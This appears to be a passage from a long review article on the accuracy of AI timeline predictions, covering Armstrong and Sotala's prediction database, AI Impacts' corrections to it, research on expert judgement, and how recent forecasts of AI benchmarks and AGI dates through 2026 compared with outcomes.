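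For 37 of these people, he calculated the gap between the predicted arrival of AI and the predictor's expected death. If someone had made a prediction after the age of 80, he used their age at the time as their life expectancy. The predicted dates ranged from 41 years before death to 184 years after it, and six (16%) were within five years of death. The predictions barely clustered near the end of life, since seven people expected AI in their last ten years, compared with three in the ten years before that and five in the ten years after death. The 2012 paper's larger set of 55 probably includes several predictions by the same people, since Sotala had found only 46 predictors in August.

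The results are less clear for Kelly's version. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute said in its *September 2012 Newsletter* that people had "no substantial tendency" to expect AI within their own lifetimes, citing the absence of clustering. But most people could expect to live to see AI without their predictions clustering near death. Of 65 predictions, 31, or just under half, fell within the predictor's lifetime. Kelly had also found that about half of his predictors expected to see the Singularity, though he generously assumed that they would live to 100, and he took this as support for the idea. Neither count shows that "most" predictions fall within a lifetime.

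Maes may still have been right about the people she studied. AI Impacts pointed out in *The Maes-Garreau Law* that uploading a mind could save someone from death fairly directly, whereas human-level AI would not obviously do so. Wishful thinking might therefore affect predictions about uploading much more than predictions about AI. Sotala observed that younger people were more likely to expect AI within their lifetimes, as would happen if people of all ages guessed roughly the same number of years ahead.

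### The advice to be less certain

Armstrong and Sotala ended the 2012 paper by recommending "dramatically increasing the uncertainty in any AI timeline prediction". In the talk, Armstrong gave two reasons that don't depend on comparing experts with non-experts.

One of Armstrong's reasons for wide uncertainty about AI timelines was that predictors disagreed. Someone who confidently predicts AI in 2040 is claiming that everyone with a different date is wrong, which would require extraordinary evidence. Giving a wide range requires less evidence because it contradicts fewer people. His other reason came from forecasts of brain emulation, which he considered the best timeline predictions available because they break the problem into parts and explain why hard work should be enough to solve it. His colleague Anders Sandberg had simulated when emulation might arrive under three scenarios, and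 the results were spread over the whole century. Armstrong argued that if the best forecasts were that uncertain, most others should be at least as uncertain.

In its *December 2012 Newsletter*, the Singularity Institute told supporters that nobody could confidently call AI either near or distant. Some readers found the advice hard to apply. One commenter on the August post concluded that he should treat the predictions as pure noise and base none of his decisions on arguments about the subject. Others objected that ignoring the subject also meant acting on a view of it, and that people who distrust experts usually end up trusting their own guesses, which are no better supported.

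## Which of those findings survived re-examination?

AI Impacts did most of the re-examination. It published an edited version of the database in May 2015, and Grace published a correction of the 2012 paper a year later. Both were possible because Armstrong and Sotala had released their data.

### The column that apparently did not mean "expert"

In their 2012 paper, Armstrong and Sotala compared experts with non-experts and concluded that there seemed to be no such thing as an expert on AI timelines, because "no category of predictors stands out from the crowd".

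On 17 May 2016, Grace pointed out that the published spreadsheet has no column dividing people into experts and non-experts. It has eight columns for how each predictor arrived at the prediction. Six match methods in the authors' own scheme, such as causal models and philosophical arguments, and the other two are "restatement" and "unclear". Grace concluded that someone had misread one of the eight, "expert authority", as meaning that the predictor was an expert.

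The comparison could plausibly have used only this column. In it, 62 predictions have the "expert authority" label and 33 do not, which exactly matches the paper's counts of expert and non-expert predictions. Sotala himself suggested that the comparison must have used this column.

Judging from the comments in the spreadsheet, Grace thought the label covered both predictions by experts who relied on intuition without giving further reasons and predictions by non-experts who relied on what experts said. The 33 remaining predictions were also a mixture, because they included experts who used a model or an argument along with most of the non-experts.

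Five people appear in both groups: the roboticists Rodney Brooks and Hans Moravec, the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber, the statistician I. J. Good, and Kurzweil. Grace remarked that it is less surprising that experts and non-experts predict alike "when they are literally the same people". But these repeated entries make up only a little over 10% of the data, so they were not the main problem. She also listed people who seemed to be in the wrong group if "expert" means someone who works in AI. Ben Goertzel and Marcus Hutter, who both work on AGI, were not labelled experts, but Brad Darrach, who had written about a robot for *Life* magazine in 1970, was.

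Grace counted only about ten obviously dubious entries out of 95, and another 30 that were dubious for other reasons, so the label and real expertise do overlap. But the overlap is too loose for the result to show much about experts. Armstrong and Sotala had accidentally found instead that predictions labelled "expert authority" look much like the rest. She didn't think this was very interesting, because whether someone mentions their reasons on a given occasion is probably fairly random. For example, Kurzweil's date doesn't change much depending on whether he mentions computer hardware.

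Both authors accepted the correction. In a post about the error Grace had found, Sotala explained that he had coded the data one way and that a misunderstanding then arose about what the coding meant. He was embarrassed by the mistake but proud that they had shared the data that exposed it. When some readers concluded that the paper's whole case against expert predictions had failed, he added that three other lines of evidence were unaffected: experts disagreed widely, many past predictions had proved false, and psychological research suggested that expertise would be very hard to develop in this field.

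That is mostly fair, but the first of these three depended on the error more than he implied. The paper had measured disagreement among "experts" using the same 62 predictions, so a new grouping was needed to show how much people who really worked in AI disagreed.

### What the groups look like when sorted by occupation

Grace did not have time to classify all the predictors and repeat the analysis, but she published anyway so that people would stop relying on the result. As the best available substitute, she included an existing AI Impacts graph that sorts predictors into AGI researchers, other AI researchers, futurists and everyone else. She thought the groups looked fairly different.

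Armstrong then contributed an analysis of the same four groups that could replace the one in the paper. He counted how many people in each group had predicted that AI would arrive in 10 to 25 years, and how many had predicted that it would take more than 75 years.

| Group | 10–25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
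| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

Armstrong called the data "incredibly sparse". He did not give the size of each group, but the percentages are all consistent with groups of 13 AGI researchers, 22 other AI researchers, 15 futurists and 8 others. If those numbers are right, the 13% in the last group represents one person.

The row for AI researchers supplies the evidence missing from Sotala's defence. About a quarter of them expected AI within 10 to 25 years, and nearly as many thought it was more than 75 years away. So AI researchers do disagree widely, and this finding no longer depends on the misread column.

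The reconstructed group sizes also show how comparing two broad groups can mislead. If AGI and AI researchers count as experts and everyone else as non-experts, 13 of 35 experts (37%) and 8 of 23 non-experts (35%) chose the 10-to-25-year range. The paper had reported nearly the same similarity, but it arises because each side combines an optimistic group with a more pessimistic one. The similarity also disappears for distant dates, since 17% of these experts and 30% of the non-experts chose dates more than 75 years ahead. With so few people, none of these differences is secure, so the original claim is best regarded as untested rather than reversed.

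Armstrong thought that every group except "others" still had a clear tendency to predict AI in 10 to 25 years. This seems right for AGI researchers and futurists but doubtful for the other AI researchers. In that last group, 27% of predictions fell in this range, compared with about 15% if the group's predictions for the next 75 years had been spread evenly, a difference of two or three people.

The peak at twenty years also looks lower and broader than it did in the 2012 paper, where 36% of all predictions fell 16 to 25 years ahead. In Armstrong's new figures, the same share is spread over a range about 50% wider. The two counts are not strictly comparable, because the new one apparently uses AI Impacts' edited data and its different way of reading dates.

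### Why failed predictions look short

Armstrong and Sotala had also argued that recent predictions probably shared the faults of older ones, because the 15 predictions that had already failed looked so much like the rest. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* raises the serious objection that short-range predictions come due first, so at any given time they are overrepresented among the failures.

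A simple case shows how large this effect can be. Suppose that 30 people make predictions in 1980, another 30 in 1990 and another 30 in 2000. Each time, ten people say that AI is ten years away, ten say twenty and ten say thirty. Nobody's habits change over the whole period. If there is still no AI when the 2010 deadlines pass, the failed predictions are these:

- all 30 of the ten-year predictions, which came due in 1990, 2000 and 2010;
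- 20 of the twenty-year predictions, from the groups of 1980 and 1990;
- 10 of the thirty-year predictions, from the group of 1980 alone.

The failed predictions divide 3:2:1, even though the people who made predictions were evenly divided. Looking only at the failures would wrongly suggest that people in the past unusually favored short timelines.

Now suppose that a new group makes predictions in 2010, and that the complete set of predictions matches the failed ones. Armstrong and Sotala believed there was such a match in their data. For the complete set to divide 3:2:1 like the failed predictions, the new group would need at least 60 people who say ten years and 30 who say twenty, with nobody saying thirty. The newcomers would then be predicting very differently from their predecessors, which is the opposite of what Armstrong and Sotala inferred from the match.

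The distortion would be small if people predicted only a short time ahead compared with the gap between one group and the next. If the groups in the example were a century apart, every date the earlier group predicted would have passed before the next group made its predictions. But AI Impacts estimated that both the prediction length and the gap were around twenty years in the real database, so the problem is serious there.

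AI Impacts then suggested that the similarity might be good news, because if past predictions were bad, present ones seem to come from a different distribution. This takes the similarity too literally. Armstrong and Sotala had compared graphs by eye, one of which contained 15 predictions. The objection shows that their inference was unsound, but so few data can't support the reverse inference either.

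Comparing old and new predictions directly avoids the problem, because it includes the old predictions that have not yet failed. AI Impacts did this with its edited data, splitting it at the year 2000, and found very similar distributions. The share of people who expected AI within any given number of years differed between the two groups by at most about 15 percentage points, which could easily happen by chance. The correlation between the year of a prediction and the predicted wait was only 0.13.

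So Armstrong and Sotala may have been right that predictions had changed little, although their argument for it fails. The direct comparison is also weak evidence. Most of the predictions were made within about twenty years of each other, which left little time for habits to change. Judging by the group sizes it reports, AI Impacts compared about 18 earlier predictors with about 41 later ones. With groups this small, a standard statistical test would reliably detect a difference only if the gap approached 40 points.

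Even if the predicted wait for AI stayed exactly the same for decades, that would not prove that people were ignoring the evidence. AI Impacts pointed out that some reasonable beliefs about when AI will arrive imply the same wait at any date. For example, someone who thinks AI has a 3% chance of arriving each year, whatever has happened so far, would give a median wait of about 23 years in 1980 and could consistently give the same answer in 2010. Someone unsure whether the yearly chance was 3% or much lower should have become more pessimistic as the years passed without AI, unless progress in the field gave them a reason not to.

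AI Impacts also considered the more cynical theory that people choose a date far enough away to be safe but close enough to be exciting. It judged the evidence for this to be weak.

### The edited dataset

The edited database, which AI Impacts (2015) published on 20 May 2015 and last updated in December 2020, had 65 entries at its last count, compared with the original 95 dated predictions. The editors removed:

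- the summary results of large surveys, which they thought should be studied separately from individual statements;
- duplicate records of the same prediction from different sources;
- repeated predictions by one person within ten years;
- data that someone seemed to have collected in a biased way, where the bias could not be corrected;
- entries that did not seem to be about general AI.

They may have removed a few others for similar reasons. They also corrected typos and added some predictions that Wang and Potter had missed. A separate sheet lists the deleted entries and explains most of the deletions, so readers can reverse any they disagree with.

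These changes made little difference to the typical date. On Armstrong's method of reducing each prediction to a single year, the median stayed at 2030 and the mean rose from 2040 to 2046. Changing the method mattered more. Instead of choosing a midpoint, AI Impacts asked what each statement implies about when AI becomes more likely than not. It recorded up to two dates for each prediction:

- the earliest year by which the statement implies that AI will probably exist (the "minimum probable year");
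- the latest year by which it implies that AI will probably not exist (the "maximum improbable year").

Someone who says that AI will arrive in about 2045 gets 2045 for both. Someone who says only that AI will not arrive by 2080 gets 2080 as a maximum improbable year and nothing else, because the statement does not imply that AI will ever exist. The method can therefore include sceptical statements without assigning them an arrival date.

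Someone who says that AI will obviously exist before the year 3000 has a minimum probable year of 3000, even though they probably expect AI much sooner. AI Impacts therefore treats minimum probable years as an upper limit on when people think AI becomes likely. The median was 2037 for the minimum probable year and 2033 for the maximum improbable year. The mean was 2067 for both, but AI Impacts called the means "fairly meaningless" because a few extreme dates skewed them so much.

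Predictions differed more clearly between kinds of researcher. Among people who made predictions from 2000 onwards, the median minimum probable year was 2033 for the 13 AGI researchers, 2051 for the 16 other AI researchers, 2030 for the six futurists and 2101 for the six others. For almost any date this century, the share of AGI researchers who expected AI by then was at least 20 percentage points higher than the share of other AI researchers.

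The two groups had 13 and 16 people, so chance could explain the 18-year gap between their medians. But it makes sense that people who believe general AI is achievable soon are more likely to choose it as their field. Part of the gap could also arise if the AGI researchers made their predictions earlier, which AI Impacts had not checked. Whatever the cause, the experts' median prediction depends on which group counts as the experts.

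The predictions from before 2000 show how such medians can mislead. The seven AI researchers in that group had a median of 1988, and the eight futurists had a median of 2031. The researchers were not necessarily more optimistic, because many of them had made their predictions much earlier. If everyone predicts AI about the same number of years ahead, the earliest predictions will give the earliest dates.

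AI Impacts chose not to re-test each of the paper's findings on the edited data. Many were matters of judgement, such as whether a graph shows a "visible difference" between two groups, and AI Impacts thought its judgement might differ from the authors' even on the original data. If it had reached a different answer, it would have been unclear whether the cause was the edited data or the difference in judgement.

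### Age and predicted dates

The edited data support the paper's rejection of the Maes-Garreau law. If people predicted that AI would arrive just before they died, a 30-year-old would place it about fifty years away and a 70-year-old about ten, so age and predicted wait would have a strong negative correlation. AI Impacts found a correlation of −0.017, which is practically zero.

This evidence is better in one respect than the count in the 2012 paper, because it does not depend on how many predictions would fall near the predictor's death by chance. It also bears on Kelly's looser version of the law, in which people expect AI within their lifetimes, since older people would still have to give shorter waits. A few very distant dates can swamp a correlation like this, so the data might still hide a mild tendency. But a pattern close to the neat match Maes described could not produce a correlation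 so near zero.

### Were the early researchers absurdly optimistic?

AI researchers of the 1950s and 1960s have a reputation for wild optimism. The edited database seems to confirm it, because all six people who made predictions before 1980 expected AI in less than 30 years, the median wait for the whole set. If each had an even chance of predicting a wait below the median, the probability that all six would do so is (1/2)⁶, or about 1.6%.

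That 1.6% figure makes the case look stronger than it is. AI Impacts says it chose 2000 as its main dividing line without consciously looking at the data, but it doesn't say the same about 1980. If someone noticed the run of short predictions and then placed the line at its end, the chance of a result like this would be higher than 1.6%.

A much larger group of early researchers gave different answers. The British AI researcher Donald Michie reported a 1972 poll of British and American computer scientists working in or close to machine intelligence. According to AI Impacts' *Michie Survey*, the 67 participants split roughly evenly between expecting human-level AI in 20 years, in 50 years and in more than 50. AI Impacts elsewhere gives 63 respondents, perhaps because a few people skipped the question about dates. It is unclear whether Michie ran the poll himself.

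The participants also answered a question about the risk of an eventual "takeover" of human affairs by intelligent machines. About half of those who replied called the risk negligible, most of the others called it substantial, and a few called it overwhelming.

The median answer on timing was fifty years, which pointed to 2022. Grace (2015), in *Michie and overoptimism*, compared this with later surveys, whose medians were mostly thirty to forty years. Michie's respondents were, if anything, slightly less optimistic. In 2015, almost three quarters of their predictions had not yet been proven wrong. Grace concluded that researchers hadn't predicted "twenty years" every year since the 1956 Dartmouth conference, which helped found the field.

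The poll offered only about five answers, with nothing between twenty and fifty years, so some who chose fifty may have expected a shorter wait. This weakens the comparison but doesn't reverse it, because a person rounding to the nearest option would have chosen fifty only if they expected a wait of at least 35 years, which is still longer than the edited database's 30-year median.

Grace also noted that the respondents to Michie's survey far outnumbered the other predictions from the period. The original database had only 11 other predictions from before 1980. A twelfth entry, attributed to Firschein and Coles, was apparently Michie's survey again.

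When Armstrong explained in 2012 that nobody in the database before the 1990s had looked more than fifty years ahead, a LessWrong reader tried to recall a survey that was probably Michie's. About a third of Michie's participants had looked more than fifty years ahead, but their answers were lost when the survey was reduced to a single date. The impression that early researchers were all optimists comes partly from how the database was compiled and partly from who chose to speak in public.

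### Public statements and survey answers

Most entries in the database are statements that people volunteered, so they probably over-represent people who expect AI soon. Surveys should have less of this bias, although the people who agree to answer may still be unusual.

To measure the difference, AI Impacts compared seven sets of survey answers with statements by similar kinds of people in its edited database. The survey median was later in three cases, by 7, 11 and 23 years, and two years earlier in one. In the other three, it fell within the range that AI Impacts expected. AI Impacts described the overall difference as "on the order of a decade", but only as a ballpark figure.

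The 23-year gap may be too precise a figure. AI Impacts got it by comparing the median of 2085 in a 2005 survey by Bainbridge with a median of 2062 for statements by people outside AI and futurism. But its own table of groups gives that category a median of 2101 for predictions made since 2000, which would put the survey 16 years earlier than the statements rather than 23 years later. AI Impacts does not explain the discrepancy, and adding or removing one entry can change the median of such a small group a lot.

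Two of the surveys that fell within the expected range also have imprecise medians. AI Impacts' *AI Timeline Surveys* lists the median answer from AI@50, a 2006 conference, as more than fifty years, so the date of 2056 used in the comparison is only a lower limit. The median in Klein's 2007 survey of 888 participants was between 2030 and 2050, and the comparison used the later date. The 11-year gap comes from a series of interviews by Kruel that AI Impacts counted both as statements and as a survey.

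The true gap could be larger than the comparison shows. The survey dates are often the years in which people thought AI would become more likely than not, while AI Impacts reads public statements in a way that may give later dates than that. Public statements therefore seem likely to lean towards early dates, as one would expect, but the size of the effect is very uncertain. The most striking case is Michie's survey, which had a median of fifty years at a time when all six public predictors in the edited data gave less than thirty.

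### Corrections to the papers, and dates that have since passed

Neither prediction paper seems to have been formally corrected. In *Academic Papers*, his list of publications, Sotala warns that one conclusion of the 2012 paper is flawed, refers readers to Grace's article and adds that the overall conclusion is "mostly unaffected". The list has no warning beside the 2014 paper, even though that paper repeats the finding of "no visible difference" between expert and non-expert predictions and cites the 2012 paper for it. Armstrong and colleagues could not have known about the error, because Grace found it two years after the 2014 paper came out.

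Sotala and Yampolskiy published a formal corrigendum in *Physica Scripta* to correct mistakes in the reference list of their survey of responses to AGI risk, but the withdrawal of a main finding of the 2012 paper appears only on websites.

Anyone can count how many more of the predictions have failed since 2012, because the file that Armstrong released with *AI timeline prediction data* includes his single-year estimate for each one. No one seems to have published such a count. The summary figures allow only a rough calculation. About half of the 95 estimates were for 2030 or earlier, and 15 predictions had failed by 2012, so the dates for a little over thirty more should pass by the end of 2030.

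However, a prediction is not necessarily false because the date Armstrong assigned to it has passed. Where he read a phrase such as "within thirty years" as a range, his estimate is fifteen years earlier than the predictor's own deadline. A fair count would also have to judge each prediction by the kind of machine the predictor meant. The newly failed predictions would again include too many short ones, for the same reason as the first 15.

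| Finding | Standing after re-examination |
|---|---|
| Predicted dates vary widely | Stands. Armstrong's regrouped figures show wide disagreement among AI researchers too. |
| Experts and non-experts predict alike | Withdrawn. Both authors accept that it rests on a misread column. |
| Predictions cluster 15 to 25 years ahead | Weakened. AGI researchers and futurists often predict AI in 10 to 25 years, but the evidence for other AI researchers is slight. |
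| Recent predictions share the faults of failed ones, because the two look alike | Unsound, because short predictions fail first. Predictions from before and after 2000 do look similar, on thin data. |
| People do not predict AI just before their own deaths | Supported. Age and predicted wait are almost uncorrelated. |
| Nobody before the 1990s looked more than fifty years ahead | Wrong about researchers in general. About a third of Michie's participants did. |

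## Are experts bound to be poor at forecasting AI?

The error Grace found removed one reason for distrusting expert timelines, but Armstrong and Sotala had another that did not depend on their database. Psychologists had spent decades studying which tasks experts do well, and predicting the arrival of AI has most of the features associated with poor expert judgement. Armstrong and Sotala therefore thought people should expect experts to predict the date poorly.

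### Which tasks do experts do badly?

The features come from a 1992 paper by the psychologist James Shanteau. According to Armstrong and colleagues, the main result of this research is that experts' performance depends mostly on the nature of the task. The table gives Shanteau's list in plainer words.

| Experts tend to do well when | Experts tend to do badly when |
|---|---|
| What they are judging stays the same | What they are judging keeps changing |
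| They judge things | They judge behaviour |
| They agree on what they are looking at | They disagree on what they are looking at |
| The problem is fairly predictable | The problem is less predictable |
| People expect some errors | People expect few errors |
| The task repeats | The task is unique |
| They get feedback | They get no feedback |
| They can analyse the problem objectively | They can only analyse it subjectively |
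| The problem breaks into parts | The problem does not break into parts |
| Decision aids are common | Decision aids are rare |

Armstrong and Sotala put most weight on feedback. A weather forecaster who gives a 70% chance of rain finds out the next day whether it rained, and after a few hundred such forecasts can check whether it rained about 70% of the time. Someone who predicts AI in forty years may wait forty years for a single result. Experts perform much worse when feedback is late or absent, because they have only untested impressions to work from.

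The only feature that Armstrong and Sotala found clearly favourable was that people expect some errors. This is a small advantage, because tolerance of errors presumably helps by letting experts learn from them, and without feedback experts never find out which forecasts were wrong. Armstrong and Sotala did not discuss the other features one by one, and they called their assessment subjective. For instance, they were unsure whether a prediction about human-level AI is about a thing or about behaviour.

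An individual expert can still make the task easier by breaking the problem into parts or by practising on related questions that do give feedback. Armstrong and Sotala found that surprisingly many predictors did neither. Their examples of dates based only on feeling include Armstrong's own 2007 prediction.

### Grind and insight

The paper also distinguishes two ways in which people might achieve AI: "grind", which is hard work and money applied to a problem that they will solve, and "insight", which is a new and unexpected idea.

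People predict grind fairly well. Project managers often estimate a project's length well, provided they aren't working on it themselves. Video games usually come out not absurdly far from their announced dates, even though they require a lot of creative work. Moore's law is the most predictable case, because the efforts of many engineers average out into a steady trend.

Insight is much harder to predict. The paper's main example is the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 that mathematicians had studied intensively without proving. Mathematicians seldom try to predict when someone will solve such a problem. Its age suggests that a proof is not imminent, but doesn't narrow the date much. AI could be even harder to predict, because nobody can list the insights it needs, whereas everyone knows what is missing for the Riemann hypothesis. Prediction would be easier if several different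 insights could each lead to AI, but the paper argues that this assumption needs good grounds.

None of this makes a grind forecast more reliable than an insight forecast. A forecast of when computers will match the brain's processing power is a grind forecast, but it is of little use unless the forecaster also shows that AI needs no new ideas. Many predictors skipped that step. Armstrong and Sotala thought that forecasts of brain emulation were among the few that came with a convincing argument for it. In the 2014 paper, Armstrong and colleagues added that grind and insight differ in degree. That seems right, and it makes it harder to decide how wide a forecast's error bars should be.

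### Models instead of bare judgement

Where experts do badly, a simple formula often does better. Armstrong and Sotala describe a procedure in which experts spell out their criteria, build a model from them, and use the model to make the prediction, which is often more accurate than the experts' direct answers. Armstrong and colleagues concluded that the best predictions about AI probably come from "well decomposed models".

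A model makes a forecast easier to criticise, because readers can see each assumption and change the ones they dislike. It is less clear that a model makes an AI forecast more accurate. The evidence cited for this is a 2000 review by Grove and colleagues, which compared clinicians' judgements with mechanical rules in fields where researchers could check many predictions against what happened. Nobody can check a model of AGI's arrival that way. Writing down the steps stops an expert from being inconsistent, but if nobody knows how much computing power AGI needs, that part of the model will still be a guess.

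To choose between experts who disagree, Armstrong and Sotala suggested looking at the experts' track records, their willingness to make clear predictions, their contact with empirical evidence, and how rigidly they hold their theories. Interim forecasts can provide a track record, and Kurzweil is Armstrong and Sotala's main example of someone who made them. But judging these qualities is subjective, and the two thought that in most cases of strong disagreement it would be impossible to tell who was right.

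### How poor is "poor"?

AI Impacts, in *Accuracy of AI Predictions* (2015), agreed that AI shares several features with areas where people predict badly, but drew a milder conclusion. It had not investigated how much worse predictions get when those features are present, and Armstrong and Sotala give no figure either. Experts also predict some things very well. Physicists predicted the Higgs boson, and chemists can predict the outcomes of reactions. A list of features cannot settle the main question, which is where AI falls between these cases and those where prediction is hopeless.

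AI Impacts also argued that even if many individual predictions are badly wrong, the whole collection could still be a reasonable guide to which decades are more likely. It guessed that forecasts of AI deserve less trust than forecasts on many other subjects, but could still be "fairly informative".

Some of the disagreement is about what counts as human-level AI rather than when it will arrive. AI Impacts quotes interviews with two AI researchers, Pei Wang and Nils Nilsson. Wang took "roughly as good as humans" to mean a machine that processes information on roughly human principles, even if its abilities differ from ours. Nilsson took the question to be about when AI could do around 80% of human jobs at least as well as people. Because they were dating different things, their answers could be decades apart and both be right.

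AI Impacts worried most about a bias towards early dates, which comes from who becomes an AI researcher and which predictions get published. It guessed that predictions from groups selected for optimism have medians around two decades too early, and that publication bias accounts for less than a decade. These are rough guesses, but they would justify moving a published date later as well as widening the range around it.

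Armstrong and Sotala advise being much less certain about when AI will arrive. A wider range of dates makes early arrival more likely as well as late arrival, so "nobody knows when AI will arrive" does not mean "AI is a long way off". Suppose that in 2012 someone's beliefs about AI's arrival formed a bell curve centred on 2050. With a standard deviation of five years, they would give AI about a 0.1% chance of arriving by 2035. With a standard deviation of fifteen years, they would give it about 16%. Armstrong's own 80% range was 5 to 100 years. If he divided the remaining 20% equally between the two ends, he gave AGI a 10% chance of arriving by 2017.

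### Forecasts that have come due

Forecasters now get far more feedback than they did in 2012, because researchers regularly measure AI systems on standard tests and ask people to predict the scores. Armstrong and Sotala recommended this kind of related practice.

The early results were mixed. In 2016 AI Impacts asked 352 researchers when AI would reach various milestones. Scott Alexander, in *Through a Glass Darkly*, joked that nobody had predicted the AI revolution except these experts. A blog post from the research organisation Rethink Priorities scored the forecasts that had come due and found a Brier score of 0.21. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event occurred, 0 if not), so 0 is perfect and always saying 50% scores 0.25. The experts therefore did only a little better than someone with no opinion, though deciding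 which milestones AI had reached was partly subjective.

A larger test began in 2022. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, 169 people took part, some of them specialists and others "superforecasters" with proven records on questions about world events. On 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025, the two groups were about equally accurate overall. But both underestimated AI. In the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, it reports the probabilities they had given to the scores that AI systems actually achieved on three tests:

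| Test | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (mathematics problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU (questions from many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY (reading comprehension) | 43.5% | 20.1% |

None of the experts' figures is proof of poor forecasting by itself, since events with a 25% chance happen often. The superforecasters' figures are worse, so a good general forecasting record evidently didn't prevent poor forecasts here.

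The institute then set up the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly surveys AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Its *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes forecasts for LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of difficult programming problems. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives forecasts of the 80% time horizon, a measure devised by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. This is the length of software task, measured by the time a human expert would need, that a model completes 80% of the time.

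In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, panelist Benjamin Todd (2026) compared his own and others' forecasts with events up to October 2026. The table combines his figures with the institute's.

| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench Pro | Median expert: 14% in 2026, 33% by the end of 2030 | 33% soon after the survey closed |
| METR's 80% time horizon at the end of 2026 | Medians: experts 3.4 hours, superforecasters 3.5, public 3 | 3 hours 6 minutes by 8 May 2026 |
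| FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | Todd: 32% at the end of 2026, 97% in 2030 | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion at the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd gives a higher LiveCodeBench Pro score, 53%, for the end of 2025. The test's problems change over time, so the two scores may not be comparable, but by either one the median expert's forecast was about five years too late.

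These comparisons exaggerate the error somewhat, because a forecast that is too slow fails early. A model that reached 3.5 hours in June would already have matched the superforecasters' median for December, but nobody could show that a forecast of 20 hours was wrong until the year ended. A count of failed forecasts made in October therefore includes too many slow ones, much as the predictions that had failed by 2012 included too many short timelines. Todd's own forecast of $225 billion in revenue for leading AI companies by the end of 2026 may yet prove too high. The 2022 tournament is better evidence because it covered a fixed set of questions that had already resolved, and forecasts there also tended to be too slow.

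Although some things went faster than expected, Todd and most other forecasters correctly predicted that AI would not yet have large effects on GDP or employment. He also thought company leaders had been slightly too optimistic, and that their forecasts would have been fairly good if readers had allowed six to eighteen months for what the leaders expected in six. This roughly fits AI Impacts' point about selection, though the bias seems to be months on these short-range questions, whereas AI Impacts had guessed it was decades for AGI.

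### The mathematics forecasts

Forecasts about mathematics come closest to testing the claim that people cannot predict insight. Two of Armstrong and Sotala's examples, the Riemann hypothesis and the question of whether P equals NP, are among the Millennium Prize problems, famous problems that each carry a million-dollar prize.

In December 2024, AI Impacts surveyed over 1,000 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. Todd reports that their median estimate for when AI would solve a problem of this kind was about 2054. The experts in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) gave a median probability of 60% that AI would help solve one by 2040. Todd himself put the chance at 7% by the end of 2027. In September 2026 an AI system apparently solved one, although mathematicians had not yet validated the result when Todd wrote, and he thought validation could take several years.

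If the solution holds up, the survey's median was 28 years too late. Armstrong and Sotala were right that it is hard to predict when such achievements will come, but few sceptics about AI timelines would have guessed that the error would be in that direction. Todd says he had expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new ideas. He had treated the need for insight as a reason to expect a long wait, but by Armstrong and Sotala's argument it is only a reason for wide error bars.

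### Have the forecasters learned?

Todd says that he corrected two mistakes by the end of 2025. AI progress had sped up in 2024, and he had often set his forecasts halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the faster trend continued. He had also read test scores too literally. When a model's score is low, a rise from 2% to 4% can represent as much progress as one from 10% to 20%, because both are doublings, so a forecast of steady two-point gains will be far too slow. Todd considers his later forecasts more accurate, which is plausible, but he is judging his own work on a small number of forecasts.

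The evidence is weaker for the panel as a whole. Its time-horizon forecasts of spring 2026 were too low, though by much less than its earlier forecasts for LiveCodeBench Pro. The forecasters may have learned, or looking eight months ahead may just be easier than looking five years ahead. Their timing was also slightly unlucky. The survey ran from 20 April to 11 May, and the best measured horizon was 1.5 hours when it opened. METR doubled that figure three days before the survey closed, when many people had probably already answered.

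*AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of very rapid progress published in 2025, made the opposite mistake and overestimated the pace. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) calculated that progress on measurable quantities had been about 65% as fast as in their own scenario, and later raised the figure to about 75%. But the scenario underestimated revenue. Todd notes that it projected $38 billion a year for the largest AI company in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion.

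Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland were unusually willing to revise their forecasts. During 2025, Kokotajlo moved his median date for AGI from 2027 to about 2030. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) then reported in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that progress had been faster than they expected, and they moved their dates earlier. They now thought METR's time horizon was doubling about every four months, rather than their earlier estimate of five and a half. They define an "automated coder" as the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write software. Kokotajlo's median date for this moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. Their group, the AI Futures Project (2026), gives a similar shift for Lifland, from early 2032 to mid-2030.

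AI forecasters now get feedback on milestones, and at least some of them respond to it. To that extent, the claim that they must work without feedback is out of date.

### Does this make dates for AGI more accurate?

Better milestone forecasts help predict AGI only if forecasters know how the milestones relate to it, and working that out still takes a lot of judgement. In the April 2026 revisions, Kokotajlo moved his date earlier partly because he lowered the time horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one. He lowered it because a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, impressed him. METR can measure the length of the tasks a model can complete, but no measurement had shown that one year was the right requirement.

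If the 80% time horizon started at 1.5 hours in April 2026 and doubled every four months, it would reach one working year (2,000 hours) in roughly autumn 2029 and three working years in roughly spring 2030. If it doubled every five and a half months, it would reach one working year around early 2031. Kokotajlo's median was earlier than all of these dates, so he apparently also expected the doublings to get faster.

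In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) admitted in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that this method had "huge weaknesses". They did not know which time horizon would correspond to an automated coder, or whether any finite one would. People also disagreed strongly about whether the trend would accelerate, and different answers led to vastly different dates. The update added two methods, one based on AI companies' revenue and the other on how much AI speeds up their software engineers. Using several methods is an improvement, but someone must still decide what level of revenue or speed-up would count.

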